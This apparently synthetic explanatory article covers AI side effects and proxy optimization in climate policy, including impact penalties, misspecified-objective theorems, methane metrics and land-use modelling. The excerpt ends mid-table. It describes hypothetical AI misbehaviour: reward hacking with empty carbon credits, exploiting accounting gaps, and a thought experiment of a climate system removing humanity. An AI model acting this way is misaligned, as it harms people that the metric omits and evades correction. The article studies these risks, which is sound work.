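# Accounting for side effects when an AI pursues a planetary goal such as cutting emissions

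## A single global target and the harms it leaves out

Governments and international agencies often state planetary goals as a single number, such as tonnes of greenhouse gas emitted in a year, degrees of global warming, or years of healthy life lost to disease. An artificial intelligence (AI) system given such a goal searches for the actions that improve the number most. Accounting for side effects means finding out what else those actions would change, measuring the changes, and deciding how much they should count against a plan. AI safety researchers have worked on this mostly with simulated robots in very small worlds. Climate economists and policymakers have faced the same problem at full scale, though they usually use other names for it.

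An AI asked to "cut global emissions as far as you can" might consider three plans. One is to build wind and solar farms and close coal plants. Another is to cover farmland with fast-growing crops, burn them for energy and bury the carbon dioxide (CO2), a method called bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS). A third is to buy the cheapest carbon credits, which are tradable certificates that each represent one tonne of CO2 the seller claims to have avoided or removed. If each plan cut the global total by a billion tonnes a year, all three would score the same on the target metric, the single number that the AI has to improve.

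Ways of cutting emissions that count equally in CO2 can affect local people differently. Wind and solar farms take up land and need mined metals, while closing coal plants gives nearby towns cleaner air. A count of CO2 omits both the mining and the cleaner air. Energy crops compete with food crops for land and can push out people who farm without legal title. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Lost in Translation* (2023), a critique from the campaigning side of climate policy, attributes "huge environmental costs" to bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) and expresses doubt that it will ever be feasible at scale. Carbon credits that pay to protect a forest may shut out the herders who used it.

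Cheap credits can also represent reductions that would have happened anyway. The glossary in *AR6 WGIII Annex I*, from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, counts a reduction as "additional" only if it would not have happened without the policy. A credit for sparing a forest that nobody planned to cut down fails that test, so the emissions figure is wrong, whereas the figure for the energy crops may be right but incomplete.

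### Side effects and externalities

A side effect is a change, good or bad, that results from pursuing the target but that the target metric does not record. If the objective assigns no penalty or reward to a side effect, an optimizer (any procedure that searches for the highest-scoring option) ignores it. If energy crops would cut emissions by 1.01 billion tonnes and wind and solar would cut them by 1 billion, the optimizer picks the crops, however many farms they displace.

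AI researchers often define side effects more narrowly than the IPCC does. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, told the podcast host Daniel Filan that a side effect is an impact of an AI system that is "unnecessary for achieving its objective". A robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room has caused a side effect in this sense, because it could have gone around the vase. The IPCC's "adverse side-effect" is any negative effect that a measure aimed at one objective has on another, whether or not it is avoidable. This broader definition suits planetary goals better, because almost any plan to cut emissions will put solar panels on some land, and losing the use of that land harms people even if no better plan existed.

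Side effects are much like what economists have long called externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction and so are not included in its price. A factory pays for its coal and labour but not for the harm its smoke does to its neighbours, so it burns more coal than it would if it had to pay for that harm. The two concepts differ slightly. If a farmer exhausts his own soil with energy crops, an economist would see no externality because the farmer bears the damage himself, but an AI rewarded only for cutting CO2 would ignore the soil as completely as it ignores the neighbours. A penalty in an AI's objective can make it account for a side effect, much as a tax can make the factory pay for its smoke.

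### The problem in machine learning

The current machine-learning form of the side-effects problem goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper imagines a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the shortest path, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can subtract reward for breaking the vase, but the room also contains electrical sockets and walls, and listing every possible disruption may not be feasible. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment may therefore "implicitly express indifference" over the rest, and the agent may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on its task. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* later supplied a theorem about objectives that omit attributes people value. Amodei and colleagues described avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding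 what economists call negative externalities, and noted that a side effect everyone likes need not be avoided. They distinguished side effects from "reward hacking", in which an agent raises its score in a way that defeats the task's purpose. The energy crops are a side effect in the full sense, while the empty carbon credit is closer to reward hacking.

Turner and Multicore point out in *Impact Regularization* that when reward loses value with time, the best policy for crossing a room is to sprint and make a huge mess. The deadlines on climate targets could similarly favor fast plans that cause more harm.

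Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has given a planetary version of the vase example. Wells reports in *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity's downfall* that Russell imagined a climate control system told to return CO2 to preindustrial levels, which works out that the easiest way is to get rid of human beings. If it were forbidden to kill anyone, it might instead persuade people to have fewer children until none are left. This thought experiment, which is not a prediction about any actual system, illustrates why adding prohibitions to an objective one at a time is a poor defence, because the optimizer moves to the next-easiest plan that nobody thought to forbid.

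Amodei and colleagues also expected side effects to be bad on average, because people have already arranged the world to suit themselves and a random change is more likely to spoil something than to improve it. This reasoning is fair for an office but only partly true for the climate. Farms, ports and cities do sit where past conditions favoured them, but the status quo also includes the present level of greenhouse gases, which the AI has been asked to change.

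### The penalty formula

If nobody can list every harm, a designer can try to penalize change in general. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had already written such an objective down: the AI's ordinary goal minus a scaled penalty for its impact on the world. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form that covers most later proposals:

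**total reward = task reward − λ × deviation from a baseline**

In symbols, R(s) = R_task(s) − λ · d(s, b), where s is the actual state of the world at a given moment and b is the state chosen for comparison. The subtracted term is the impact penalty. A designer who uses it makes three choices:

- the baseline b, such as the world as it would be had the AI done nothing;
- the deviation measure d, the rule that turns the difference between the actual world and the baseline into a number;
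- the penalty weight λ (lambda), which sets how much one unit of deviation counts against one unit of task reward.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) explains how the formula is supposed to separate intended effects from side effects. An agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, but it does not have to break a vase to cross a room. Both acts are irreversible, so a ban on irreversible acts would rule out the omelette too. A suitably weighted penalty would instead outweigh the few seconds gained by walking through the vase, but not the large reward for the omelette.

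The same arithmetic applies to the emissions plans. In an invented example, wind and solar earn 100 points of task reward with a deviation of 10, and energy crops earn 105 points with a deviation of 50. The energy crop plan scores higher at λ = 0, but the wind and solar plan scores higher once λ passes 0.125, because 105 − 50λ is then less than 100 − 10λ. Once λ passes 10, the wind and solar plan also scores below zero, so the best option is to do nothing.

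Using the formula requires the AI to predict what its actions will do. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, therefore list the world model, which the AI uses to make predictions, as a separate problem from the baseline and the measure of impact. The predictions can be exact in a simulated room, but for a planet, the deviation of 50 in the example would come from a disputed model.

### Three terms from climate and health policy

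An integrated assessment model (IAM) is a computer model that joins the economy, energy, land use and climate. A cost-minimizing IAM starts from a fixed limit, such as a ceiling on warming, and searches for the cheapest combination of technologies and land uses that stays within it. A cost-benefit IAM converts climate damage into money, weighs it against the cost of cutting emissions, and searches for the path with the highest total welfare, with no fixed ceiling. Both kinds include only what modellers have put in, although the IPCC describes IAMs as tools for analysing "whole system" transformation pathways. A harm therefore affects the result only if it is included as a cost or a limit.

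Solar geoengineering, or solar radiation modification (SRM), means deliberately reflecting some sunlight away from the Earth to reduce climate change caused by accumulated CO2. In the University of Chicago lecture *Climate as a 4D Problem*, the physicist David Keith (2026) explains that the main method would be to add aerosols, which are fine airborne particles. Most proposals would put them in the stratosphere. The particles cool the planet but do not remove the CO2. An AI scored on global temperature could therefore reach its target without cutting emissions, while an AI scored on emissions would have no reason to use SRM. Stopping SRM suddenly would cause rapid warming, known as "termination shock".

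A disability-adjusted life year (DALY) is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Statisticians calculate the total by adding years of life lost to early death and weighted years lived with illness. Someone who dies 30 years before a reference life expectancy contributes 30. Years lived with illness are multiplied by a weight between 0 for full health and 1 for a state equivalent to death, so ten years with a condition weighted 0.2 contribute 2. The total puts malaria, depression and road injuries on one scale, which makes it an obvious target metric for an AI whose task is to reduce disease. However, it does not measure how a health programme treats people or how the programme affects anything other than health.

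### Why a planet is harder than a room

In the household examples the intended effect is small, such as moving a box, and nearly everything else should stay as it was. A planetary goal aims at an enormous effect, and a penalty on change counts that effect too. Armstrong and Levinstein illustrate this with an asteroid on course for the Earth. A low-impact requirement would prevent an AI from aiming the laser that would deflect it, because a world that escapes the asteroid differs vastly from one that does not. Cutting emissions raises the same problem, since success means different power stations, different farms and a different climate for centuries. A penalty heavy enough to save the farmland might block the entire programme.

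To get around this, Armstrong and Levinstein propose splitting the job between two AIs. One computes the laser's horizontal coordinate and the other computes the vertical. Each estimates its own impact by assuming that the other is switched off, in which case the laser would miss whatever coordinate it gave. Both AIs therefore give correct coordinates, and the laser deflects the asteroid. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that the scheme fails if the AIs can move around and see that the other is running. An AI that managed emissions for decades would observe a great deal, so the scheme seems of little use there.

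Lindner and colleagues describe how designers normally write a reward, watch what the agent does, and revise the reward several times. Because there is only one planet, a planetary AI could rehearse only in models, which contain only the effects somebody thought to include. There is also no earlier attempt to learn from. The Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) notes that humankind is now, for the first time, contemplating deliberate interventions in the Earth system at planetary scale, with consequences that could span centuries.

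Delay also makes side effects harder to account for. When the robot breaks the vase, its designer sees the damage at once. A newly planted forest takes decades to store the carbon that a credit may already have counted, and a change in land use can take as long to show its full harm. By then, reversing the change may also do harm. Naiff and Goel observe that this harm can be severe when the changes were made long ago, because other people may have made decisions that depend on them. For example, if a family left its land to make way for energy crops and has since found work and a home elsewhere, clearing the crops would not bring the family back.

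When a household robot breaks a vase, the vase usually belongs to the person who gave the robot its task. A request to cut global emissions may come from one government while the fields lost as a result are in another country, and some of the people affected are not yet born. The people affected never asked for the action and may have no way to stop it. Many small decisions could also add up to harm them. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact, which is how greenhouse gas emissions built up.

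### Climate policy as evidence

Many fields besides AI write down an objective and optimize it. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, notes that control theorists minimize cost functions, operations researchers maximize rewards, and economists maximize the welfare of groups. An integrated assessment model (IAM) is also an optimizer, in which modellers write the objective and a solver finds the best answer. The Heinrich Böll Foundation complains that IPCC models disproportionately favour carbon removal, particularly bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), and attributes this to how modellers design them. "Disproportionately" is an advocate's judgement, and the foundation plainly opposes BECCS, but the mechanism is credible. An optimizer whose objective rewards energy and buried carbon, and gives little or no weight to other uses of the land, will use a lot of land. An AI with the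 same objective would probably do much the same.

Markets are a looser case. A firm that must hold a certificate for each tonne it emits will look for the cheapest valid one, and the rule that defines validity serves as the written objective. Russell takes the comparison further in John Thornhill's NZ Herald article, describing the fossil fuel industry as an AI system with profit as its fixed objective, "a machine that has human components but functions as a machine".

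The analogy is weakest for the human components, because people and firms have motives of their own. A seller who exaggerates the danger to a forest does it for money, which is evidence about fraud more than about objectives, so the record of carbon markets can overstate the harm that a bad objective does. The record can also understate that harm, because people hold back from things that a written target would permit. A manager whose bonus depends on lower emissions does not consider removing the population, since law, custom and ordinary decency rule it out even though the bonus scheme does not. An AI may lack those constraints. IAMs have no motives, which makes them cleaner evidence, but they only produce pathways on paper, and people decide whether to follow them.

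Lindner and colleagues study only the side effects that would remain if an oracle found the best possible policy for the stated reward, which excludes harm from poor learning. A similar test for a climate programme is whether the harm would still have occurred if everyone involved had pursued the written target honestly and competently. This test includes harm from growing energy crops on farmland but excludes harm from forged credits. It also includes credits that follow every rule but pay for a forest that was never in danger, where the fault lies with whoever wrote the rule for what counts as a tonne.

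## Choosing the target metric

Every target metric leaves something out, and how much that matters depends on how strongly the AI optimizes the metric. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell use a mathematical model to work out when optimizing an incomplete objective more strongly leaves people worse off than they were at the start. The same reasoning helps in deciding whether to score a climate AI on tonnes of emissions, degrees of warming or human welfare.

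### What happens to the things a metric omits

The model represents the world as a list of L attributes that people value, such as food, wildlife and clean air. True utility U rises with each attribute. Each attribute uses some of a shared resource, and a limit on that resource, written C(s) ≤ 0 for a state s of the world, prevents them from all increasing forever. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The designer gives the AI a proxy objective that includes only J of the L attributes, and the AI keeps improving the proxy for as long as it runs.

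According to Theorem 1, if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. Suppose the world has settled and wildlife, which the proxy omits, is still above its minimum. Lowering wildlife a little would free some of the shared resource, which the AI could use to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy would rise, so the world had not settled. This can happen even if the AI has no dislike of wildlife, as long as wildlife takes up something useful, such as land.

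Take an invented case with four attributes: emissions cuts, food, wildlife and livelihoods. Each is at least 0, and their squares can add up to at most 100, which makes an attribute more expensive to raise the higher it already stands. True utility is the plain sum of the four. The world starts at (1, 5, 5, 7), where the squares add up to exactly 100 and utility is 18. The designer asks only for emissions cuts, and the AI shrinks the other three in proportion to make room. If x is the level of emissions cuts, true utility is

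U(x) = x + 17 × √((100 − x²) / 99).

| Emissions cuts (the proxy) | Food | Wildlife | Livelihoods | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 18.0 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 19.3 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 6.1 | 19.8 |
| 8 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 18.3 |
| 9 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 16.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |

At first the proxy and true utility rise together, so anyone who judged the programme by its early results would have approved of it. Utility peaks near 19.8 when emissions cuts reach about 5. Once cuts pass about 8.2, the world is worse than it was at the start, although the proxy is still climbing. The last step, from 9 to 10, adds one unit of emissions cuts and destroys 7.4 units of everything else.

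Adding attributes to the proxy helps, but it can still leave people worse off than at the start. If the designer asks for the sum of emissions cuts, food and wildlife, the AI ends with each of those at about 5.8 and livelihoods at 0. Utility is then 17.3, below the starting 18. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the same resource limit to a system that recommends online content, where the attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Users eventually end up worse off whichever two attributes the designers put in the proxy.

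Theorem 1 does not prove that the final state is bad, since an attribute's floor might be tolerable. Theorem 2 gives the conditions for unlimited loss. First, for any level of utility, the states that are both possible and at least that good must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction must make the world either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough floor. Optimizing any proxy that rises with the attributes it mentions will then push true utility below any chosen level. Compactness is both necessary and sufficient for this guarantee, and diminishing returns, together with some technical assumptions, are enough to ensure compactness. In the example, the floors at 0 stop the loss at 10.

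### When a narrow metric does no harm

This argument holds only when the attributes compete. Closing a coal plant, for example, cuts CO2 and also cleans the air, even if the AI was only asked to cut CO2. But once the coal plants are closed, further cuts require land, money or changes in people's habits, and the attributes start to compete.

Weak optimization is also harmless. An AI that stopped at 5 in the example would achieve almost the highest possible utility, which is 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5). But it is hard to know when to stop, because the proxy rises steadily from 1 to 10 and doesn't show where utility peaks.

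A designer can also revise the proxy along the way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the gain in utility per unit of resource spent on it. In the example, this is 1 divided by twice the attribute's level, so sensitivity starts at 0.5 for emissions cuts and about 0.07 for livelihoods. A designer who tells the AI to raise the most sensitive attribute is guaranteed an improvement, provided that the steps are small and the AI gives up other attributes only to free resources for the one it is raising. The guarantee lasts until emissions cuts reach about 4.5, the same level as food and wildlife. If the AI might wreck other attributes for a tiny gain in the proxy, the only sure way to avoid a loss is to switch the AI off at once.

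A stronger method has the AI trade the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one while keeping the rest fixed. In the example, the AI trades emissions cuts against livelihoods and keeps food and wildlife at 5. One such trade takes the world from (1, 5, 5, 7) to (5, 5, 5, 5).

These repairs work only if somebody knows the sensitivities, the AI does not obstruct changes to its objective, and the world changes slowly enough for people to react. Climate law changes slowly. New Zealand's provides for a review of the national 2050 target every five years, according to the Ministry for the Environment's *Government Response to the Climate Change Commission Report* (2025). An AI that could buy farmland within weeks would be far past 8.2 before the first review.

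The model also makes inaction look better than it is, because nothing in its world changes while the AI is off. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares an AI's results with what would have happed had nobody deployed it. It calls a result detrimental if it falls below that level, and how catastrophic the result is depends on how far it falls towards the value of a world unrelated to human preferences. A warming planet gets worse even without the AI, so if utility were sliding from 18 to 15 anyway, an AI that ended at 17.3 would have done some good.

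### A complete list with the wrong weights

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves that a metric can fail even if it includes everything people value. The paper studies proxies that rise with every attribute people value but trade the attributes off at different rates than people do. It responds to an objection in *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) that the earlier model considers only proxies that leave out some attributes entirely.

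Their result concerns the frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. If the range of possible states is bounded, then for any point on the frontier, some proxy that rewards every attribute has its maximum at that point. Optimizing a complete proxy can therefore do as much damage as the worst point on the frontier allows. Their example is an AI that runs a restaurant and is rewarded for both meals served and customer satisfaction. If the proxy gives meals too much weight, the AI gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more of them.

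In the four-attribute example, people value the attributes equally. If the proxy includes all four but gives emissions cuts double weight, the AI ends at a utility of 18.9, an improvement on 18. With triple weight, utility ends at 17.3, the same as when the designer leaves out livelihoods. With ten times the weight, it ends at 12.8.

Cross and colleagues prove that harmful proxies exist but don't estimate how often training would produce one. Some of their proofs rely on contrived cases, such as a proxy that resembles human values everywhere except for a thin spike at the worst possible state, which they concede is not particularly natural. Wrong weights are a much more ordinary problem. Nobody knows the correct exchange rate between a tonne of CO2 and a hectare of wetland, so any global welfare metric will have some of its weights wrong by an unknown amount.

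Because pre-deployment checks can miss such errors, Cross and colleagues favour designs that limit optimization. They mention quantilizers, which choose from among the best few per cent of options instead of always taking the top one. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) instead proposes giving the AI several proxies, each with its own threshold for acceptable performance, and testing it on proxies it did not see in training. For example, designers might train a climate AI on emissions, food prices and river flows, then check how its plans affect bird populations. This would catch a neglected attribute only if someone had thought to hold back a test for it.

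Economists call the wider pattern Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to collapse once a central bank relies on them for control. People usually shorten it to "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." The law covers both the energy crops, whose CO2 figure is right but incomplete, and the empty carbon credits, whose figure is wrong. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems apply only to cases like the energy crops, because the AI in their model does deliver the attributes in its proxy.

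### Emissions, concentration, temperature or welfare

A climate target can limit human emissions, the buildup of those gases in the air, the warming they cause, or the resulting harm to people. An AI could take a different shortcut to meet each of these targets.

| Target metric | What it records | A cheap unwanted route |
|---|---|---|
| Annual emissions | Tonnes released in a year, under a set of accounting rules | Shift emissions to where the rules do not count them |
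| Concentration | The amount of greenhouse gas in the air | Move CO2 from the air into the sea |
| Temperature | Average warming at the surface | Solar geoengineering |
| Welfare | Estimated benefits minus estimated harms, usually in money | Protect whatever the estimate values most |

Annual emissions are the easiest to assign to a country or a company, which is why most targets use them. But a national total depends partly on the rules about what to include. New Zealand leaves international shipping and aviation out of its 2050 target. The target counts CO2 from a flight between Auckland and Wellington but not from one between Auckland and Sydney, so an AI scored on it would have no reason to reduce emissions from the Sydney flight. The Ministry for the Environment defends the exclusion by arguing that international bodies already regulate those sectors and that most other countries do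 the same. The exclusion may be sensible policy, but an optimizer would still exploit it. A target for a single year also places no limit on emissions before that year. New Zealand closes that gap with a series of emissions budgets covering the years leading up to 2050.

Instruments can measure the atmospheric concentration of CO2 directly, so no accounting rule can change it. Russell used this metric in his story of a climate system told to restore CO2 to its preindustrial level. Besides getting rid of people, such a system might pump CO2 into the deep ocean, which would lower the concentration in the air but make the seawater more acidic. A target for CO2 alone would also ignore methane.

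A temperature target is closer than an emissions target to what people care about. But unlike an emissions target, it gives an AI credit for solar geoengineering, which is probably the cheapest way to lower temperature, and for keeping some air pollution. The sulphur particles from coal plants and ships reflect sunlight, although people die from breathing them.

A welfare target, of the kind that cost-benefit integrated assessment models (IAMs) already use, is meant to cover every effect, but its weakness is how it weights them. If modellers value a harm by what its victims would pay to avoid it, a flooded suburb in a rich country can outweigh a ruined harvest in a poor one, because poor farmers have less money. An AI could then score well by protecting expensive property.

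Moving the target from emissions to temperature to welfare brings the metric closer to the real goal, but it also widens the range of actions that can earn a score. Emissions targets fail largely through bookkeeping, which an auditor can inspect, whereas the damage from a failed temperature target is physical and may be global. This is a fair argument for scoring a powerful optimizer on emissions and using temperature and welfare as checks on the result. That approach requires good bookkeeping, and the hardest part is deciding how to add up different gases.

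### Adding up different gases

Governments usually convert every greenhouse gas into tonnes of CO2 equivalent. The standard conversion factor is the 100-year global warming potential, or GWP100, which is the extra energy one tonne of a gas traps in the century after its release, divided by the figure for one tonne of CO2. The IPCC's sixth assessment gives a factor of about 27 for methane from livestock and other biological sources. The 100-year period is a convention, and over 20 years the factor is about 80, because methane traps a lot of heat early and then breaks down.

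GWP100 gives the herd and the power station the same score, which hides a difference in how the two gases behave. Much of the CO2 from a power station stays in the air for centuries, so a station that runs at a constant rate adds to the warming every year. Methane lasts for about twelve years. If a herd stays the same size, each year's methane roughly replaces what has decayed, and the warming it causes stays almost level. Jocelyn Turnbull of Earth Sciences New Zealand explains in the Science Media Centre's *NZ’s new targets to manage its methane emissions* that CO2 emissions must fall to zero to stabilize the amount in the air, whereas methane emissions only have to stop rising.

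Climate physicists devised GWP* ("GWP-star") to follow temperature more closely. It scores methane mainly by how much the rate of emission has changed over 20 years. In the usual formula, with E as methane emissions in ordinary CO2 equivalent,

E* = 4.53 × E(this year) − 4.25 × E(20 years ago).

| Methane 20 years ago | Methane this year | Score under GWP100 | Score under GWP* |
|---|---|---|---|
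| 100 | 100 | 100 | 28 |
| 50 | 100 | 100 | about 240 |
| 100 | 70 | 70 | −108 |

A steady herd still scores 28, because the climate takes a long time to respond fully to past emissions. A herd that has shrunk by 30 per cent gets a negative score, as if it were removing CO2 from the air. That roughly matches the effect on temperature, since the planet cools a little when methane falls.

An AI could exploit either scale. Under GWP100, it could let CO2 rise by 27 tonnes for every tonne of methane it cut and report no change. According to the GWP* formula, repeating that swap every year would cool the planet for roughly a century and warm it after that. Under GWP*, the AI would benefit from cutting methane shortly before a deadline. Each tonne avoided would at first count for more than four times its GWP100 value, but most of that credit would disappear 20 years later.

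GWP* also raises a question of fairness. The first two rows of the table could describe two countries that release the same amount of methane this year. The country whose herds were already large scores 28, and the one whose herds have doubled scores about 240. The scores are a reasonable measure of who is adding to the warming, but using them to divide up the duty to cut emissions rewards whichever country polluted first.

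Greenpeace's *NZ’s controversial methane targets could spark global race to the bottom* (2026) reports modelling by the think-tank Cerulogy of the ten largest meat and dairy exporters. If those countries cut methane by 0.6 per cent between 2020 and 2030, they could report a 30 per cent reduction under GWP*. Almost all of that reduction would come from growth in emissions between 2000 and 2010, which raises the 2020 figure but not the 2030 figure. This is a strong objection to using GWP* for percentage targets. Greenpeace's other main example is weaker. If the same countries cut methane by 30 per cent, they could report minus 898 million tonnes in 2030 under GWP*, against 640 million by the standard count. That cut would be a real change and would reduce the warming from their livestock, although Greenpeace says the countries would report the negative figure "without making any real change".

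### New Zealand's methane target

The Otago Daily Times' *Methane target lowered, taxes ruled out* reports that New Zealand has about 10 million cattle and 26 million sheep, and that nearly half of its greenhouse gas emissions come from agriculture. The country's climate law sets separate targets for long-lived gases, which must reach net zero by 2050, and for biogenic methane, the kind that comes from livestock and rotting waste. From 2019 the methane target was a cut of 24 to 47 per cent below 2017 levels by 2050.

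In November 2024 the Climate Change Commission, an independent adviser set up under the climate law, recommended raising the lower end of that range, making it 35 to 47 per cent. A month later the government published the findings of a scientific panel, which it had asked only how far methane would have to fall for its warming effect in 2050 to be no greater than in 2017. The panel answered 14 to 24 per cent. The Ministry for the Environment points out that the government did not ask the panel to recommend a target.

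In October 2025 the government announced that it would adopt the panel's range as its target anyway, and ruled out a tax on farm methane. Parliament took the bill through all its remaining stages on 9 December, the day after its introduction, according to the legislative history in the New Zealand Parliament's *Climate Change Response (2050 Target and Other Matters) Amendment Act 2025* (2025). The Act replaces "24% to 47%" with "14% to 24%" and requires a report on a further review by the end of 2040. Officials will still measure progress as a percentage cut in methane itself, and the principle of no additional warming determined the size of that cut. Greenpeace is therefore not quite accurate in treating the decision as an adoption of GWP*.

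Supporters of the change can point to the physics of stable warming. Luke Harrington, a climate scientist at the University of Waikato, told the Science Media Centre that a cut of 10 to 25 per cent would stop New Zealand's methane from adding to warming, and that deeper cuts would reverse some of its past contribution. He also noted that the old range came from IAM scenarios that were not designed for setting national targets. Dave Frame, a physicist who sat on the panel, argued that the earlier law assumed other countries would make far more progress than they have, and that a commitment out of step with theirs might not last politically. Even so, he was disappointed that ministers had ruled out a price on methane.

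The economic case rests on modelling by the Ministry for the Environment, which estimated that the Commission's full package, including deeper cuts in long-lived gases, would leave gross domestic product 2.2 per cent lower in 2050 and agricultural output 17 per cent lower. The package would have reduced the warming New Zealand causes by 3 to 5 per cent by 2050 and by 20 to 27 per cent by 2100. Most of the benefit would therefore come after 2050, the year for which the ministry estimated the cost.

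Opponents reply that stable warming is too modest a goal when the world is already too warm. James Renwick, a climate scientist at Victoria University of Wellington and a former member of the Commission, called the change a major step backwards and said it fell short of the Paris Agreement's standard of "highest possible ambition". Because methane decays quickly, cutting it is one of the few ways to get some cooling within decades. An objective function with a no-additional-warming target would not penalize the warming that the 2017 herd sustains, so reducing that warming would not improve an optimizer's score.

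Another odd feature of the principle is that the cut New Zealand needs for no additional warming gets smaller as other countries pollute more. Laura Revell, an atmospheric chemist who also served on the panel, explained that extra methane has less effect when the air already holds a lot of it.

Some of the dispute comes from using different baselines. Christina Hood, a climate policy consultant, said the weaker target would cause about as much extra warming as tripling all of New Zealand's other emissions until 2050. The ministry found that it would make no difference to warming. Both can be right, because Hood compared the weaker target with the old one, while the ministry compared it with projected emissions, in which methane already falls about 25 per cent by 2050.

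Harrington thought the role of science largely ends once it has established which cuts produce which temperatures, and that the choice between stabilizing methane's warming and reversing it is a value judgement. He preferred a cut of 25 to 35 per cent. He also argued that, to be consistent, a government that sets its methane target by temperature should apply the same reasoning to CO2, which would mean reaching net zero sooner. New Zealand relaxed its methane target but kept its CO2 date at 2050.

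The target may change again. The governing coalition lost its majority in the November 2026 election and needs the support of the centrist Opportunity Party (Reuters, *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count*, 2026). Opportunity had promised to bring methane targets back into line with the Commission's advice, which Greenpeace welcomed (*Opportunity climate policy a step in the right direction*, 2026). Its leader, Qiulae Wong, has since said the party's minimum demand is to preserve the status quo on climate (News Wire, *Opportunity says the status quo on climate would meet its coalition bottom*, 2026), so the party could join a government that keeps the 14 to 24 per cent range.

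## Deciding which effects to count

If a harm counts against an optimizer's score only when it falls inside the boundary of the accounts, the optimizer can improve its score by moving the harm outside. Climate economists call this leakage when the harm is emissions. New Zealand's exclusion of international flights leaves a small gap of this kind. In 2009 a group of American modellers tested what would happen if the accounts left out the world's forests.

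### One model with two carbon taxes

Wise, Calvin and colleagues (2009) used an integrated assessment model (IAM) called MiniCAM in *The Implications of Limiting CO2 Concentrations for Agriculture, Land Use, Land-use Change*. They published the main results in *Science* in May 2009. MiniCAM divides the world into 14 regions and runs to 2095 in 15-year steps. At each step it finds the prices at which supply matches demand for every crop, fuel and type of land. Landowners in the model favour whichever use they expect to pay best, so farming spreads into forest and grassland when rents rise.

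The team set a limit on atmospheric CO2 in 2095 and met it in two ways. In one run, a worldwide tax applied only to CO2 from fossil fuels and industry. In the other, carbon in soils and plants had the same price, so landowners lost money by clearing forest and made money by letting it grow. The table compares the runs for a limit of 450 parts per million (ppm), a little above the present level.

| | Tax on fossil and industrial CO2 only | Tax on land carbon too |
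|---|---|---|
| Forest | Nearly all unmanaged forest gone by 2100 | Forest area grows |
| Energy crops | More land than all other crops together | A smaller expansion |
| CO2 from land-use change, 2005–2095 | About 1,540 billion tonnes | About 90 billion tonnes |
| Wheat price late in the century, compared with 2005 | More than ten times as high | Roughly three times as high |
| Carbon price needed | Highest | About 70 per cent lower |

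The forest loss described for the first run comes from a report at the time, Mongabay's *Excluding forest carbon from climate policy will spur massive deforestation* (2009). The threefold rise in the wheat price is inferred from wheat revenue, which about tripled, and the harvest, which hardly grew.

The tax on fossil fuels made biomass more valuable to power stations, especially those that were paid for each tonne of CO2 they captured and buried. Demand for energy crops pushed up land rents, and landowners cleared forest to grow them. Nobody paid for the carbon this released, which peaked at more than 37 billion tonnes of CO2 a year. The ceiling still applied, so the fossil fuel tax had to rise further to make up for the lost forests, which made biomass more valuable again.

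Both runs met the ceiling, so someone who checked only the concentration of CO2 in 2095 would have seen no difference between a world with wild forests and one without them. MiniCAM simulates many buyers and sellers, each responding to prices, so no planner in the model wanted the forests cleared. An AI that searched directly for the cheapest plan would face the same prices and have the same reason to clear them.

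The size of the effect depends heavily on crop yields, which Wise and colleagues assumed would rise by 0.25 per cent a year in the second half of the century. When they froze yields at 2005 levels, farming took over almost all wild land by 2095 even without a climate policy.

Zhao, Mignone and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs in land-based carbon removal measures*, repeated the comparison in GCAM, the successor to MiniCAM. Wise was one of the four authors, and another works for ExxonMobil. With a carbon budget for 2 °C and no price on land carbon, the world had on average 445 million hectares less forest and other natural land than with a full price, an area larger than India. Land-use change released 230 billion tonnes of CO2 without the price, whereas the land absorbed 150 billion with the full price. The effect is in the same direction as in the 2009 result, but the emissions from land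 are about a seventh as large.

In the newer model, staple crops cost about 50 per cent more by 2100 with the full land price, partly because new forest took over farmland. Zhao and colleagues estimate that each $100 on a tonne of CO2 raises staple prices by 7.4 per cent, and that the price on land carbon accounts for 4.5 percentage points of that. Wise and colleagues found a similar effect in earlier runs for a 500 ppm ceiling. Until about 2065, maize was more expensive when land carbon was priced than under the fossil-only tax, even when they allowed no energy crops. Extending the boundary to forests therefore saves the forests partly at the expense of people who buy food, and an AI whose objective has no term for hunger would ignore that harm.

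### Boundaries that cover only part of the land

Taxing all land carbon would require measuring soils and vegetation worldwide. Calvin, Edmonds and Wise (2010), in *Bioenergy and the importance of land use policy in a carbon-constrained world*, thought this difficult, if not impossible, and tried simpler rules. They used the same carbon price each time, starting at about $10 a tonne of CO2 in 2020 and rising by 5 per cent a year, and changed only the treatment of land.

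| Rule for land | CO2 in 2095 | Land that gave way |
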